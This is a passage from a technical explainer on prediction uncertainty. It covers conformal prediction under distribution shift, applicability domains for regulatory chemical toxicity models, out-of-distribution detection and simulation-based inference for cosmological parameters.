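Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at each individual input for all possible data. Unless an exact input value has a positive probability of recurring, such a method must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. A finite dataset almost never contains another case with exactly the same input, so without further assumptions the outcome there could be anything, and only an interval that includes every possible value is safe.

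Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, with 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of the population, fell in a single group containing a tenth of the population, they would make up only 5% of that group. But Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better, so the weaker guarantee requires very wide intervals.

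These results apply to guarantees for every possible group. A chemist who names a few groups in advance can calibrate each one separately, but each needs at least nine calibration cases to get a finite 90% interval. Another approach is to calibrate on cases similar to the new one. *Dynamic applicability domain (dAD)* does this for predictions of how strongly compounds bind to proteins, choosing a separate calibration set for each compound-protein pair. This can make the intervals more relevant to the new case, but the impossibility result still applies.

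### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a limit on the coverage lost when cases are not exchangeable. For split conformal prediction, the limit is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1)

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the errors would change if the new case swapped places with calibration case i. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference that the swap would make to the probability of any event. If every dᵢ is 0.03 and there are 99 calibration cases, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 87%.

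Only changes in the errors count towards this limit. If new molecules differ from old ones in a feature that affects neither the model's predictions nor the measured property, coverage does not fall. The limit explains why small shifts do little harm, but a chemist cannot use it to check whether a particular shift is small, because calculating the distances requires knowing the errors on new cases.

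In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) partly solve this problem for classification. The true label's score is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores among the possible labels. This gives an upper limit on the coverage loss, averaged over all target levels, without labels for the new cases. The limit can be loose, though, and they note that no method can guarantee coverage under arbitrary shifts.

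When data change gradually, giving recent calibration cases more weight helps keep coverage near its target. Barber and colleagues tried this on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target of 90%. Standard conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the outcomes. When they gave each record 1% less weight than the one after it, coverage rose to 89.0% and the intervals became 7% wider. When they instead shuffled the records, which made them exchangeable, standard conformal prediction covered 89.9%, so the original shortfall came from changes over time.

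Abrupt changes are harder to handle. With the same weights, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of cases since the change. This limit is still 37 percentage points after 100 cases and takes about 300 cases to fall below 5 points.

### The same shift with very different effects

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a real test, with eight classification tasks from one set of business supply-chain records. Lee trained the models, large collections of decision trees, on data from before February 2020. Lee then calibrated them on half of the records from February to July 2020, checked coverage on the other half, and tested them on later records. The target coverage was 90%, and the results are averages over 50 training runs.

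| What the model predicted | Possible answers | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, by item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Delivery terms, by order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
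| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A shortage of data cannot explain the loss of coverage, because the calibration sets had more than 35,000 records. The size of the prediction sets did not reveal the problem either, since on the tasks that failed worst, the prediction sets shrank as coverage collapsed.

Lee also ran three standard tests for distribution shift. All three detected a shift on all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage, with rank correlations of at most 0.19. A company that stopped using a model whenever a test detected a shift would have given up the sales-office model, which still worked well, along with the three that had failed.

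Lee found a better warning sign in how much of each model's output depended on its single most important input. This share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage on the eight tasks, and 0.85 when Lee added eight tasks from other fields. For two of the worst failures, the most important input was a document number, and only about 2% of its values appeared in both the training and test records.

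This is evidence that even a little legibility can reveal a risk that does not show up in coverage figures, but it may not extend to the networks scientists use. The correlation on the eight supply-chain tasks was only 0.43 for neural networks, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few tasks. Even among the tree models, two tasks with high dependence on one input did not collapse.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

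A chemist can correct for a change in the mix of inputs if nothing else has changed. Suppose 90% of the calibration molecules belong to a familiar family and 10% to an unusual one. An interval of a certain width covers 95% of the familiar molecules and 45% of the unusual ones, which gives 90% overall. If the new molecules are half familiar and half unusual, the same interval covers only 70% of them.

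The solution is to weight each calibration error by the density ratio

w(x) = (density of x among new cases) / (density of x among calibration cases)

The ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for the familiar family and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for the unusual one. Each unusual molecule therefore counts nine times as much as a familiar one, and the interval widens until it covers 90% of the new mix. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019).

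Exact coverage requires that the relation between molecule and outcome has stayed the same and that the density ratio is known. In practice, researchers usually have to estimate the ratio. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) does this by training a second classifier to predict which group each new case comes from. The coverage guarantee, which would otherwise hold for any model, then depends on that classifier being right on average.

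### When the model chooses its own test cases

Protein design causes a distribution shift because the model is used to choose the new proteins. An engineer trains the model on measured proteins, then uses it to search for new ones with higher predicted values. This search favours proteins whose values the model overestimates.

Suppose 1,000 candidate proteins are equally good, and the model's errors on them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A 90% interval for a random candidate extends about 1.6 in each direction. But the model overestimates the candidate with the highest prediction by about 3.2 on average, so that candidate's interval will almost certainly miss the true value. The candidate stopped being exchangeable with the calibration proteins when the engineer chose it for its high prediction.

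Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. Their solution relies on the fact that designers, unlike other users, decide how to generate the new cases. In their experiments, the probability of choosing a protein x was proportional to exp(λf(x)), where f(x) is its predicted value and λ controls how strongly the design favours high predictions. When λ is 0, every protein is equally likely to be chosen. When λ is 6, a protein with a prediction 0.5 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely to be chosen. The designers also know how they generated the training proteins, so they can calculate the density ratio exactly.

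The training data influence which protein the model proposes, which complicates calibration. With plenty of data, engineers can avoid this by keeping a separate calibration set, which turns the problem into ordinary covariate shift. With little data, Fannjiang and colleagues use full conformal prediction, which does not set any cases aside. For each possible value for the new protein, the method adds the protein to the data with that value and keeps the value if the resulting error looks typical. To weight each training protein, the method calculates how likely the design process would have been to propose it if the new protein had taken its place in the training data.

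Fannjiang and colleagues tested this on 8,192 fluorescent proteins, which cover every way of combining two parent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Other researchers had already measured all of them, so the team could check every design. They trained simple linear models on 96 to 384 proteins and repeated each experiment 2,000 times. Coverage met the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary.

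The intervals also showed how far to trust the search. For red fluorescence, the average prediction kept rising as λ increased, but beyond λ = 2 the whole interval became less likely to lie above the brightness of one of the parents. An engineer who looked only at the predictions would have had no reason to stop at λ = 2. For blue fluorescence, stronger selection continued to help up to λ = 6, the highest value tested.

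The guarantee covers proteins drawn at random from the chosen distribution. If an engineer generates 1,000 designs and makes only the one with the highest prediction, the weights do not account for that extra selection.

### Infinite intervals as abstention

Weighted conformal prediction assigns a weight to the new case as well as to each calibration case, and it treats the new case's error as infinite because that error is unknown. If the new case has more than 10% of the total weight, the calibration cases have less than the required 90%, so the method abstains by returning an infinite interval.

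With 99 calibration cases that each have a weight of 1, the interval becomes infinite when the new case has a weight above 11. Such a molecule is more than 11 times as common among the new cases as among the calibration cases. An infinite interval doesn't narrow down the molecule's value, so the chemist has to measure it or find another fallback.

This kind of abstention reflects a lack of relevant data rather than noisy measurements. A common type of molecule with highly variable measurements gets a wide but finite interval, while a molecule with few comparable calibration cases gets an infinite one, even if its measurements would be precise. But the weights, like a detector of unusual inputs, cannot reveal a change in the relation between molecule and outcome.

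Fannjiang and colleagues saw infinite intervals in a second experiment, on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which deliver genes in gene therapy. They trained a neural network on about 7.5 million sequences to predict how well a shell packages its genetic cargo, and calibrated it on 10,000 others. Coverage stayed very close to 90% at every value of λ from 1 to 7. Almost no intervals were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7. They suggested a λ of 4 or 5 as an acceptable compromise.

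Counting abstentions can inflate coverage figures, because an infinite interval always contains the true value. If 17% of intervals are infinite and overall coverage is 90%, only about 88% of the finite intervals contain the true value. If 50% are infinite and overall coverage is still 90%, only 80% of the finite ones do. A user who acts only on finite intervals should therefore ask for their coverage separately.

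### Predicting only where old and new molecules overlap

Chemists who screen existing molecules usually have to estimate the density ratio, and the estimates are least stable where the calibration data contain few molecules similar to the new ones. A handful of calibration molecules may then receive most of the weight. Statisticians measure this concentration with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights when the weights add up to 1. If one of 99 molecules has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 4.

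*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching, which avoids estimating the two densities. It chooses weights, each capped at 30, that make the calibration molecules resemble the new ones on average, as measured by features from the network's last hidden layer. The selective version also selects the half of the new molecules that overlaps best with the calibration data and abstains on the rest.

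The researchers tested the method on five datasets of drug-like molecules, treating the 15% of molecules furthest from the centre of each dataset as new cases. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between actual and target coverage for targets from 50% to 90%.

| Property predicted | Standard conformal | Kernel matching, all molecules | Kernel matching, selected half |
|---|---|---|---|
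| Ability to cause mutations | 16.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity in laboratory assays | 40.9 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Passage into the brain | 42.4 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Toxicity to the heart | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Activity against HIV | 18.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The selective version's average gap was 55% smaller than that of CoDrug, an earlier method based on density estimates. But CoDrug had to make a prediction for every molecule, while the selective version could leave out the hardest half, so some of the improvement may come from easier cases. Testing the other methods on the molecules the selective version kept would show how much.

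For passage into the brain, abstention still left coverage 21 points off target among the molecules the program selected. For heart toxicity, standard conformal prediction was already close to the target, but the selective version abstained on half the molecules because Laghuvarapu and colleagues had fixed that share in advance. The molecules it leaves out are the most novel ones, which may especially interest a drug company.

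### Learning from outcomes as they arrive

A laboratory that can measure some of the new molecules can more simply use them as the calibration set. This restores the coverage guarantee, on average, for molecules from the same source, even if the model is old. Zhou and colleagues also use part of the new data to train a second model that predicts where the old one will fail. The prediction sets can then be made larger in those cases, which improves coverage there.

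If the data keep changing, the calibration has to change too. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a method for this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). After each outcome, the program adjusts the miss rate αₜ that it uses to set the next interval:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and missₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a success raises αₜ by 0.001, which narrows it. Nine successes cancel one miss, so αₜ stays level only when one interval in ten misses.

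This works for any sequence of data, even if the data are not exchangeable. If αₜ falls below 0, the intervals become infinite and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the intervals become empty and always miss, so αₜ falls. The share of misses therefore approaches the target in the long run. In this example, starting from αₜ = 0.1, the share of misses over T cases is within 91/T of the target, which is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000.

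*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that this guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average over the whole data stream. A program could satisfy it by giving infinite intervals nine times out of ten and empty ones the rest of the time.

In Lee's results, the adaptive method raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three supply-chain tasks that had failed worst. But for sales groups, the prediction sets then contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers, which is close to abstaining on every case.

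The method also needs outcomes to arrive soon enough to be useful, as they do in weather forecasting. A protein engineer has to make and measure each design, and if she tests 100 at a time, the intervals for all 100 can reflect only earlier batches. When a new batch contains unfamiliar sequences, the correction comes after those predictions have failed. If she measures only the designs with the highest predictions, she also learns nothing about the program's errors on the others.

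## Chemical safety and the declared limits of a model

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only when new molecules are exchangeable with those already measured. Chemical regulators guard against the same problem more simply, by requiring a model's developer to declare which chemicals the model is for. Companies normally cannot use its predictions for any others.

Toxicologists call these models quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs). A QSAR predicts a property, such as toxicity to fish, from numbers called descriptors that represent a molecule's structure or physical properties. QSARs range from one-line equations to neural networks. The alternative is often an animal test. Regulatory testing in the European Union used more than 15 million animals between 2015 and 2023, 40% of them for chemical safety, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to phase out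 animal testing in chemical assessments*. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) aims to replace such tests gradually, partly with computer models.

### When a prediction can replace a test

The EU's main law on chemicals is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH. It lets a company submit a QSAR result instead of a test result on four conditions, which REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)* reproduces:

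- the model has established scientific validity;
- the substance falls within the model's applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which its predictions are declared reliable;
- the result is adequate for classifying and labelling the substance or assessing its risk;
- the company documents the method adequately and reliably.

The second condition makes abstention a legal default, with a laboratory test as the usual fallback.

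EU law is stricter for biocides, such as disinfectants and insecticides. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) quotes a rule under which a QSAR may indicate that a biocide has a dangerous property but not that it lacks one. This fits the general form of Chow's rule, in which some errors are worse than others. A false all-clear is worse than a false alarm here because it may put a harmful product on the market, rather than lead to an unnecessary test.

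### The OECD's five principles

The standard for a valid model comes from the OECD, an organisation of 38 industrialised countries. Its members agreed in 2004 that a QSAR meant for regulators should come with five things, which OECD (2004) lists as follows:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the exact property that the model predicts;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
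4. appropriate measures of how well the model fits its training data, how stable it is when those data change, and how well it predicts new chemicals;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

According to an official note on the words "if possible", scientists cannot always find a mechanism that explains why a model works, and a model without one may still be useful to regulators. Developers only have to consider whether the descriptors could plausibly be linked to the effect, and document the answer. REACH made the domain a legal condition, but not the mechanism. An opaque predictor can therefore qualify if its developer states its limits.

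The second principle is harder for a neural network to meet. In guidance from 2007, the OECD wanted users to be able to reproduce a prediction and explain how the model produced it. It described neural networks as causally ambiguous and relied on validation to establish whether they were reliable enough. It also distinguished a transparent calculation from an understood one. A regression equation is easy to follow, but its descriptors may have no obvious physical meaning or plausible causal link to toxicity.

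Regulators have since become more flexible. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) interprets the second principle as requiring an unambiguous description of the algorithm, so that others can reproduce its predictions. Assessors may accept a model whose algorithm is not fully disclosed if they can run the software themselves. ECHA's *Webinar* (2024) reported that the agency had already accepted some results from AI models and assessed them in the same way as other results. The agency would not accept an answer from ChatGPT, partly because the same question might get a different answer the next day.

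### Checking each prediction

The 2023 framework added a second set of principles because regulators had found that a valid model can still produce unacceptable predictions. For each prediction, an assessor now checks that the input is correct, the substance is within the model's domain, the prediction is reliable, and it can be used to answer the regulatory question. For example, if the legal limit for solubility is 0.10 milligrams per litre, an assessor cannot tell from a highly uncertain prediction of 0.09 which side of the limit the substance is on.

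When a substance is clearly outside the model's domain, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction. The framework allows exceptions, such as when nobody can test the substance but regulators still need a number. In less clear cases, the assessor considers how well the model predicts similar substances, whether the result fits what is known about the mechanism, and whether independent models agree. The assessor then grades the overall uncertainty as low, medium or high, and usually rejects the prediction if it is high. These grades are expert judgements without error rates, so nobody can check their calibration as they could for a probability.

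ECHA's answers in the webinar show how much depends on judgement. The agency may accept a prediction for a substance just outside the permitted range of one descriptor if the model does well on closely related substances. It usually rejects predictions from a Danish database that marks each chemical as inside or outside the domain without explaining why. It has no plans to publish a list of acceptable models, and it noted that companies had sometimes assumed every prediction from an accepted model would be valid.

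Legibility also affects how much testing ECHA asks for. The agency considers tests on new chemicals more important for statistical models than for mechanistic ones, where it gives more weight to an explanation of the result and good performance on similar chemicals. This is reasonable if the mechanism is right, but it would also lead to weaker testing of a model whose mechanism is persuasive and wrong.

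### How to draw a domain

The simplest domain is a range. In an example from the OECD's 2007 guidance, a chemist knows the narcotic effects of five alcohols, from ethanol to heptanol, and fits a straight line relating the effect to molecular weight. Pentanol was not among the five, but it belongs to the same series and its weight is within their range, so it is inside the domain. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside.

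Ranges work less well with several descriptors, because they can include combinations of values that never occur in the training data. Suppose the training chemicals vary in weight and in how well they dissolve in water, but all the heavy ones dissolve poorly. A heavy molecule that dissolves well would pass both range checks even though the training data contain nothing like it.

Another approach measures how far a chemical is from the centre of the training data. The most common version is leverage. For a model with one descriptor x and n training chemicals, it is

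h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of x in the training data. By convention, a chemical is outside the domain if h exceeds 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors plus one. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* uses the same threshold for a machine-learning model.

The OECD's guidance includes a model of toxicity to a small fish, the fathead minnow, based on 86 chemicals:

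log LC50 = −0.723 × log Kow − 2.159

LC50 is the concentration, in moles per litre, that kills half the fish. Log Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. With one descriptor and 86 chemicals, the threshold is 3 × 2/86, or about 0.07. If the training chemicals had an average log Kow of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the results for three new chemicals would be as follows.

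| Log Kow | Leverage | Predicted LC50 (millionths of a mole per litre) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.02 | 20 | Accept |
| 4.5 | 0.06 | 3.9 | Accept |
| 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.73 | Refuse |

For any model with one descriptor, this rule excludes chemicals whose descriptor value is more than √5, or about 2.2, standard deviations from the average. The cutoff does not depend on the model's accuracy, because the leverage formula does not use the measured toxicities. Six of the model's 86 training chemicals exceed the threshold.

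The refusal also reflects little extra uncertainty within the model. In ordinary regression, the standard error of a new prediction is proportional to √(1 + h), so it is only about 5% larger for the refused chemical than for the first one. The main danger is that the relationship may not stay linear beyond the data, and the standard error does not account for this kind of misspecification.

A more advanced approach estimates the density of the training data around the new chemical. It can find gaps within the data's range, which leverage misses, but it usually accepts fewer chemicals.

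Developers also combine tests, and how they combine them can matter more than the tests themselves. *GenoITS*, which predicts damage to DNA, uses four tests and counts a chemical as inside the domain if it passes any of them. The OECD's guidance describes a procedure that requires a chemical to pass all of its own four tests. If each test accepted 70% of chemicals and the tests were independent, requiring any one pass would admit 99% of chemicals, while requiring all four would admit 24%.

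ECHA says experts have not agreed on the best way to define a domain, and some developers do not define one at all. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of chemicals that disrupt thyroid hormones, found no explicit domain for 32 of them, or about 37%.

### Activity cliffs

All these methods assume that similar chemicals behave similarly. Chemists call the exceptions activity cliffs, which are pairs of nearly identical molecules with very different effects.

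The OECD's guidance describes several such cases. Many simple organic chemicals harm fish through narcosis, a general depressant effect that rises with log Kow. Simple esters act this way, and adding a halogen atom such as chlorine to a plain hydrocarbon chain does not change the mechanism. But if the halogen is on the carbon next to an ester's carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to oxygen), toxicity increases drastically, because the molecule now reacts with large molecules in the fish's body. A model trained on esters and on halogenated hydrocarbons might badly underestimate the new molecule's toxicity, even though its training data included every part of the molecule.

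The cause can also be a change inside the body. Dihydroxybenzenes are benzene rings with two hydroxyl groups. When these groups are next to each other or on opposite sides of the ring, the body can convert the molecule into a highly reactive quinone, which makes it more toxic. The third arrangement has the same atoms but cannot form a quinone in this way. Such cases are hard to identify in advance because the chemical that does the damage is not the one the user enters into the model.

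Similarity scores do not solve the problem, because they can be high even when two molecules differ in a substructure that makes one of them poisonous. The Tanimoto coefficient, for example, divides the number of substructures that two molecules share by the number found in either. If each molecule has 40 and they share 38, the score is 38/42, or 0.90, whatever the effects of the substructures they don't share. That is well above the threshold of 0.528 that GenoITS uses.

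When a small structural change can sharply alter toxicity, comparing a prediction with measurements of similar chemicals helps only if some of them fall on the same side of that change as the chemical being predicted. Knowledge of the mechanism is more useful. A toxicologist who knows that a certain group reacts with proteins can exclude molecules that contain it from the model's domain, even if their descriptors look ordinary. According to the OECD's guidance, a known mechanism can also extend the domain, allowing reliable predictions beyond the range of the training data. The fifth principle, mechanistic interpretation, is therefore optional but can improve the domain that the third principle requires.

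### What a classifier's own signals can reveal

Machine-learning researchers call the same task out-of-distribution detection and have mostly studied it on image classifiers. Their detectors often reuse the classifier. Some flag an image when the classifier gives no class a high probability. Others use the image's features, the numbers the network computes just before its output, and flag the image if these are far from those of the training images. The usual distance is closely related to leverage, but it uses features the network learned instead of descriptors a chemist chose.

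Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither low confidence nor feature distance measures whether an input comes from a new class. Low confidence means that the classifier does not clearly favor one of its own classes, and distant features mean that the input has an unusual internal representation. An input from a new class may produce neither signal, because the network is trained only to tell the original classes apart.

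In one experiment, a network learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. On the ranking measure described earlier for the ECG network, where guessing scores 0.5, the feature-based detector scored 0.54 at telling the dogs from familiar images.

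They also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Using only the most useful features to calculate the distance raised the score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer would need to know what kind of images to expect before choosing them.

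Confidence was also a poor indicator of whether an image was familiar. Networks often give low confidence to familiar ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and the confidence-based detectors scored only about 0.6 at telling these from images of new classes. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Two of their conclusions go beyond what their experiments show. To estimate the best possible result, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the largest network, its error was more than 5%. They call this error irreducible, but a more flexible detector might separate features that a linear one cannot. They also argue that uncertainty from ignorance is the wrong signal because it disappears as familiar data accumulate, but they showed this only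 for a single linear layer on fixed features. The networks in a deep ensemble can still disagree about inputs far from the data, as they do in atomic simulations.

### Limits on learning to detect the unfamiliar

A detector has to compare how likely an input is among unfamiliar cases with how likely it is among familiar ones. The ratio of these two likelihoods is the density ratio used to reweight conformal prediction, but here the developer has data only for the familiar cases.

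Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs have a mean of 2 and the same spread. The best detector flags high values and scores 0.92. If the unfamiliar inputs instead have a mean of −2, the same detector scores 0.08, much worse than guessing. A detector that flags values far from zero scores 0.86 in both cases. A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect has to give up some accuracy to be safe against both.

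More data would not raise the 0.92, because the two distributions overlap. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved more generally that no method can learn this kind of detection in some settings, including ones with overlap, but that it is learnable under certain restrictions on the data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not detect errors perfectly. Guerin, Delmas and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, compared the two tasks in experiments on standard datasets. They found that very good detection of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that the detectors that rank highest on this task are not necessarily the ones that catch the most errors. They recommend judging a detector by the wrong predictions it discards.

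Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and gets 130 wrong, with 40 errors on 100 unfamiliar inputs and 90 on 900 familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would discard 40 wrong predictions and 60 correct ones, leaving an error rate of 10%. An imperfect detector of errors might discard 100 predictions of which 80 are wrong, leaving an error rate of 5.6%.

According to the OECD's 2007 guidance, a model's prediction can be wrong for a chemical inside its domain and right for one outside it. Still, declining to make predictions for unfamiliar chemicals can make sense when nobody has the measurements needed to train or test a way of detecting the model's errors.

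### The case for better detectors

Developers of these detectors can reply that some of the evidence against the detectors comes from faulty tests. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein (2023) found severe problems in most of the image collections then used as unfamiliar data for ImageNet. In some, more than half the images contained objects from the familiar classes, so detectors were penalized for correctly accepting those images. These faults cannot explain the overlap between cats and dogs, however.

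Larger networks trained on more varied data also do better. In 2021, Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan raised the best score on a difficult pair of image collections from 0.85 to more than 0.96 by using networks pretrained on a much larger collection. But that collection included many of the supposedly unfamiliar kinds of object, so part of the gain probably came from the networks having already seen them. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining generally helps, but in their tests of much larger networks, the best detectors still did worse than the linear classifier that had seen both kinds of image.

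Developers can also train a model on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found that teaching a network to be uncertain about such images improved detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the network should have been able to recognise. Adding an "unfamiliar" class to a network helped only with images similar to the training examples. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which were more like porcupines, one of its original classes.

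A separately trained detector avoids the loss of accuracy because its training does not change the predictor. It can also use information that the predictor has discarded. In one of the molecular tests described earlier, a small network trained to predict errors from molecular structure did far better than committees of the predictors, but it needed examples of the predictors' errors. A detector trained only to model familiar data needs no such examples. However, Li and colleagues found that a better model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

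Chemical regulators have an advantage here because they keep inventories of the substances that companies make and sell. The OECD's guidance describes a comparison of one model's domain with an EU inventory of existing substances. A developer could also train a detector to distinguish the model's training chemicals from those in the inventory, using samples from both distributions in the density ratio. The detector would be less useful for new substances, since regulators often keep information about them confidential and the inventories change as companies add chemicals.

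## Cosmological parameters inferred from simulated universes

A company that doubts a predicted toxicity can test the substance, but cosmologists have no such check on the numbers that describe the universe as a whole. Two of these are Ωm, the share of the universe's energy that is matter, and σ8, which measures how strongly that matter clumps together. Nobody can observe either directly, and there is only one universe to infer them from.

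Both numbers affect where galaxies form and how fast they move, but no simple formula describes the connection. Cosmologists therefore simulate universes with different parameters and train networks to infer the parameters from the galaxies. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the validity of such an inference depends on how faithful the simulator is and how well the network generalises. Tests on simulated data can check the network, but they can't show whether the simulator matches the real universe.

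### How a network learns a posterior

Bayes' rule gives the probability of parameters θ after someone has observed data x:

p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The prior p(θ) is the probability of the parameters before the observation. The likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability of these data if θ is right, and p(x) is the overall probability of the data. The likelihood is the hard term to calculate, because it requires summing over all the ways a universe with parameters θ could have produced exactly these galaxies. A simulator cannot do that sum, but it can produce examples of such universes.

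Simulation-based inference works from the examples. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, describe the most common neural version, neural posterior estimation:

1. Draw parameter values at random from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with those values to produce artificial data.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Train a network to take the artificial data and return a probability distribution q(θ | x) for the parameters behind them.
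5. Give the trained network the real data.

Training minimises the average of −log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs, which penalises the network for giving a low probability density to the true parameters. Suppose the true Ωm is 0.30 and two networks both estimate 0.32, one with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the other with 0.005. Their penalties are −2.5 and 3.6 (lower is better), because the truth is four standard deviations from the second network's estimate. If the true value were 0.32, the penalties would be −3.0 and −4.4, and the second network would do better. With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, the average penalty is lowest when the network outputs the exact posterior for a universe that behaves like the simulator.

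### Coverage tests on simulated data

The simulator also supplies test cases with known answers. A researcher simulates new universes, uses the network to compute a 90% region for each, and counts how many regions contain the true parameters. If only 70 out of 100 do, the posterior is overconfident. Chance cannot explain the shortfall, because a calibrated network's count would have a standard deviation of only 3.

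Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, ran this test on seven problems, including colliding black holes and the spread of an infection. They gave each method between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, and a large number of simulations did not guarantee good coverage. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks gave higher coverage than a typical single network, but the averages could still be overconfident.

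They argued that scientists should prefer a posterior that is too wide, which fails to rule out some wrong values, to one that is too narrow, which can rule out the right value and send research in the wrong direction.

As with conformal prediction, a useless model can still have good coverage. If every Ωm between 0.1 and 0.5 is equally likely beforehand, a network that ignores the galaxies and always outputs "0.12 to 0.48" has exactly 90% coverage. In *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) developed a stricter test. For each simulation, a researcher picks a reference point and calculates what fraction of samples from the posterior lie closer to that point than the true parameters do. If the posterior is right, every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. They proved that a posterior must be exact if it passes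 for every way of choosing the reference point from the data. A researcher can try only some of these ways, and the network that ignores the galaxies would still pass if the reference point didn't depend on the data.

Researchers have also tried to prevent overconfidence during training. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes two approaches. Balancing adds a term to the training objective that favours calibrated or underconfident posteriors, while Bayesian neural networks average over many possible sets of weights. Delaunoy tested these on 2,000 simulated universes, each of which took about 800 processor-hours. A single network trained on few simulations could be overconfident, whereas the Bayesian version gave cautious posteriors and became well calibrated with only a few hundred simulations. But it reached reasonable accuracy only after Delaunoy cut the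 influence of its prior to a hundredth of the normal weight, and neither approach guarantees coverage. The computing time needed for simulations also limits testing. Delaunoy kept 200 universes for this, few enough for chance to shift the measured coverage of a 90% region by about 2 percentage points.

### A second simulator in place of the sky

In all these tests, the training and test universes come from the same simulator. Kelly and colleagues note that a low error on held-out simulations confirms only that the network does well on that simulator's data. Conformal prediction cannot guarantee coverage on the real sky, because the real sky is not exchangeable with simulated ones.

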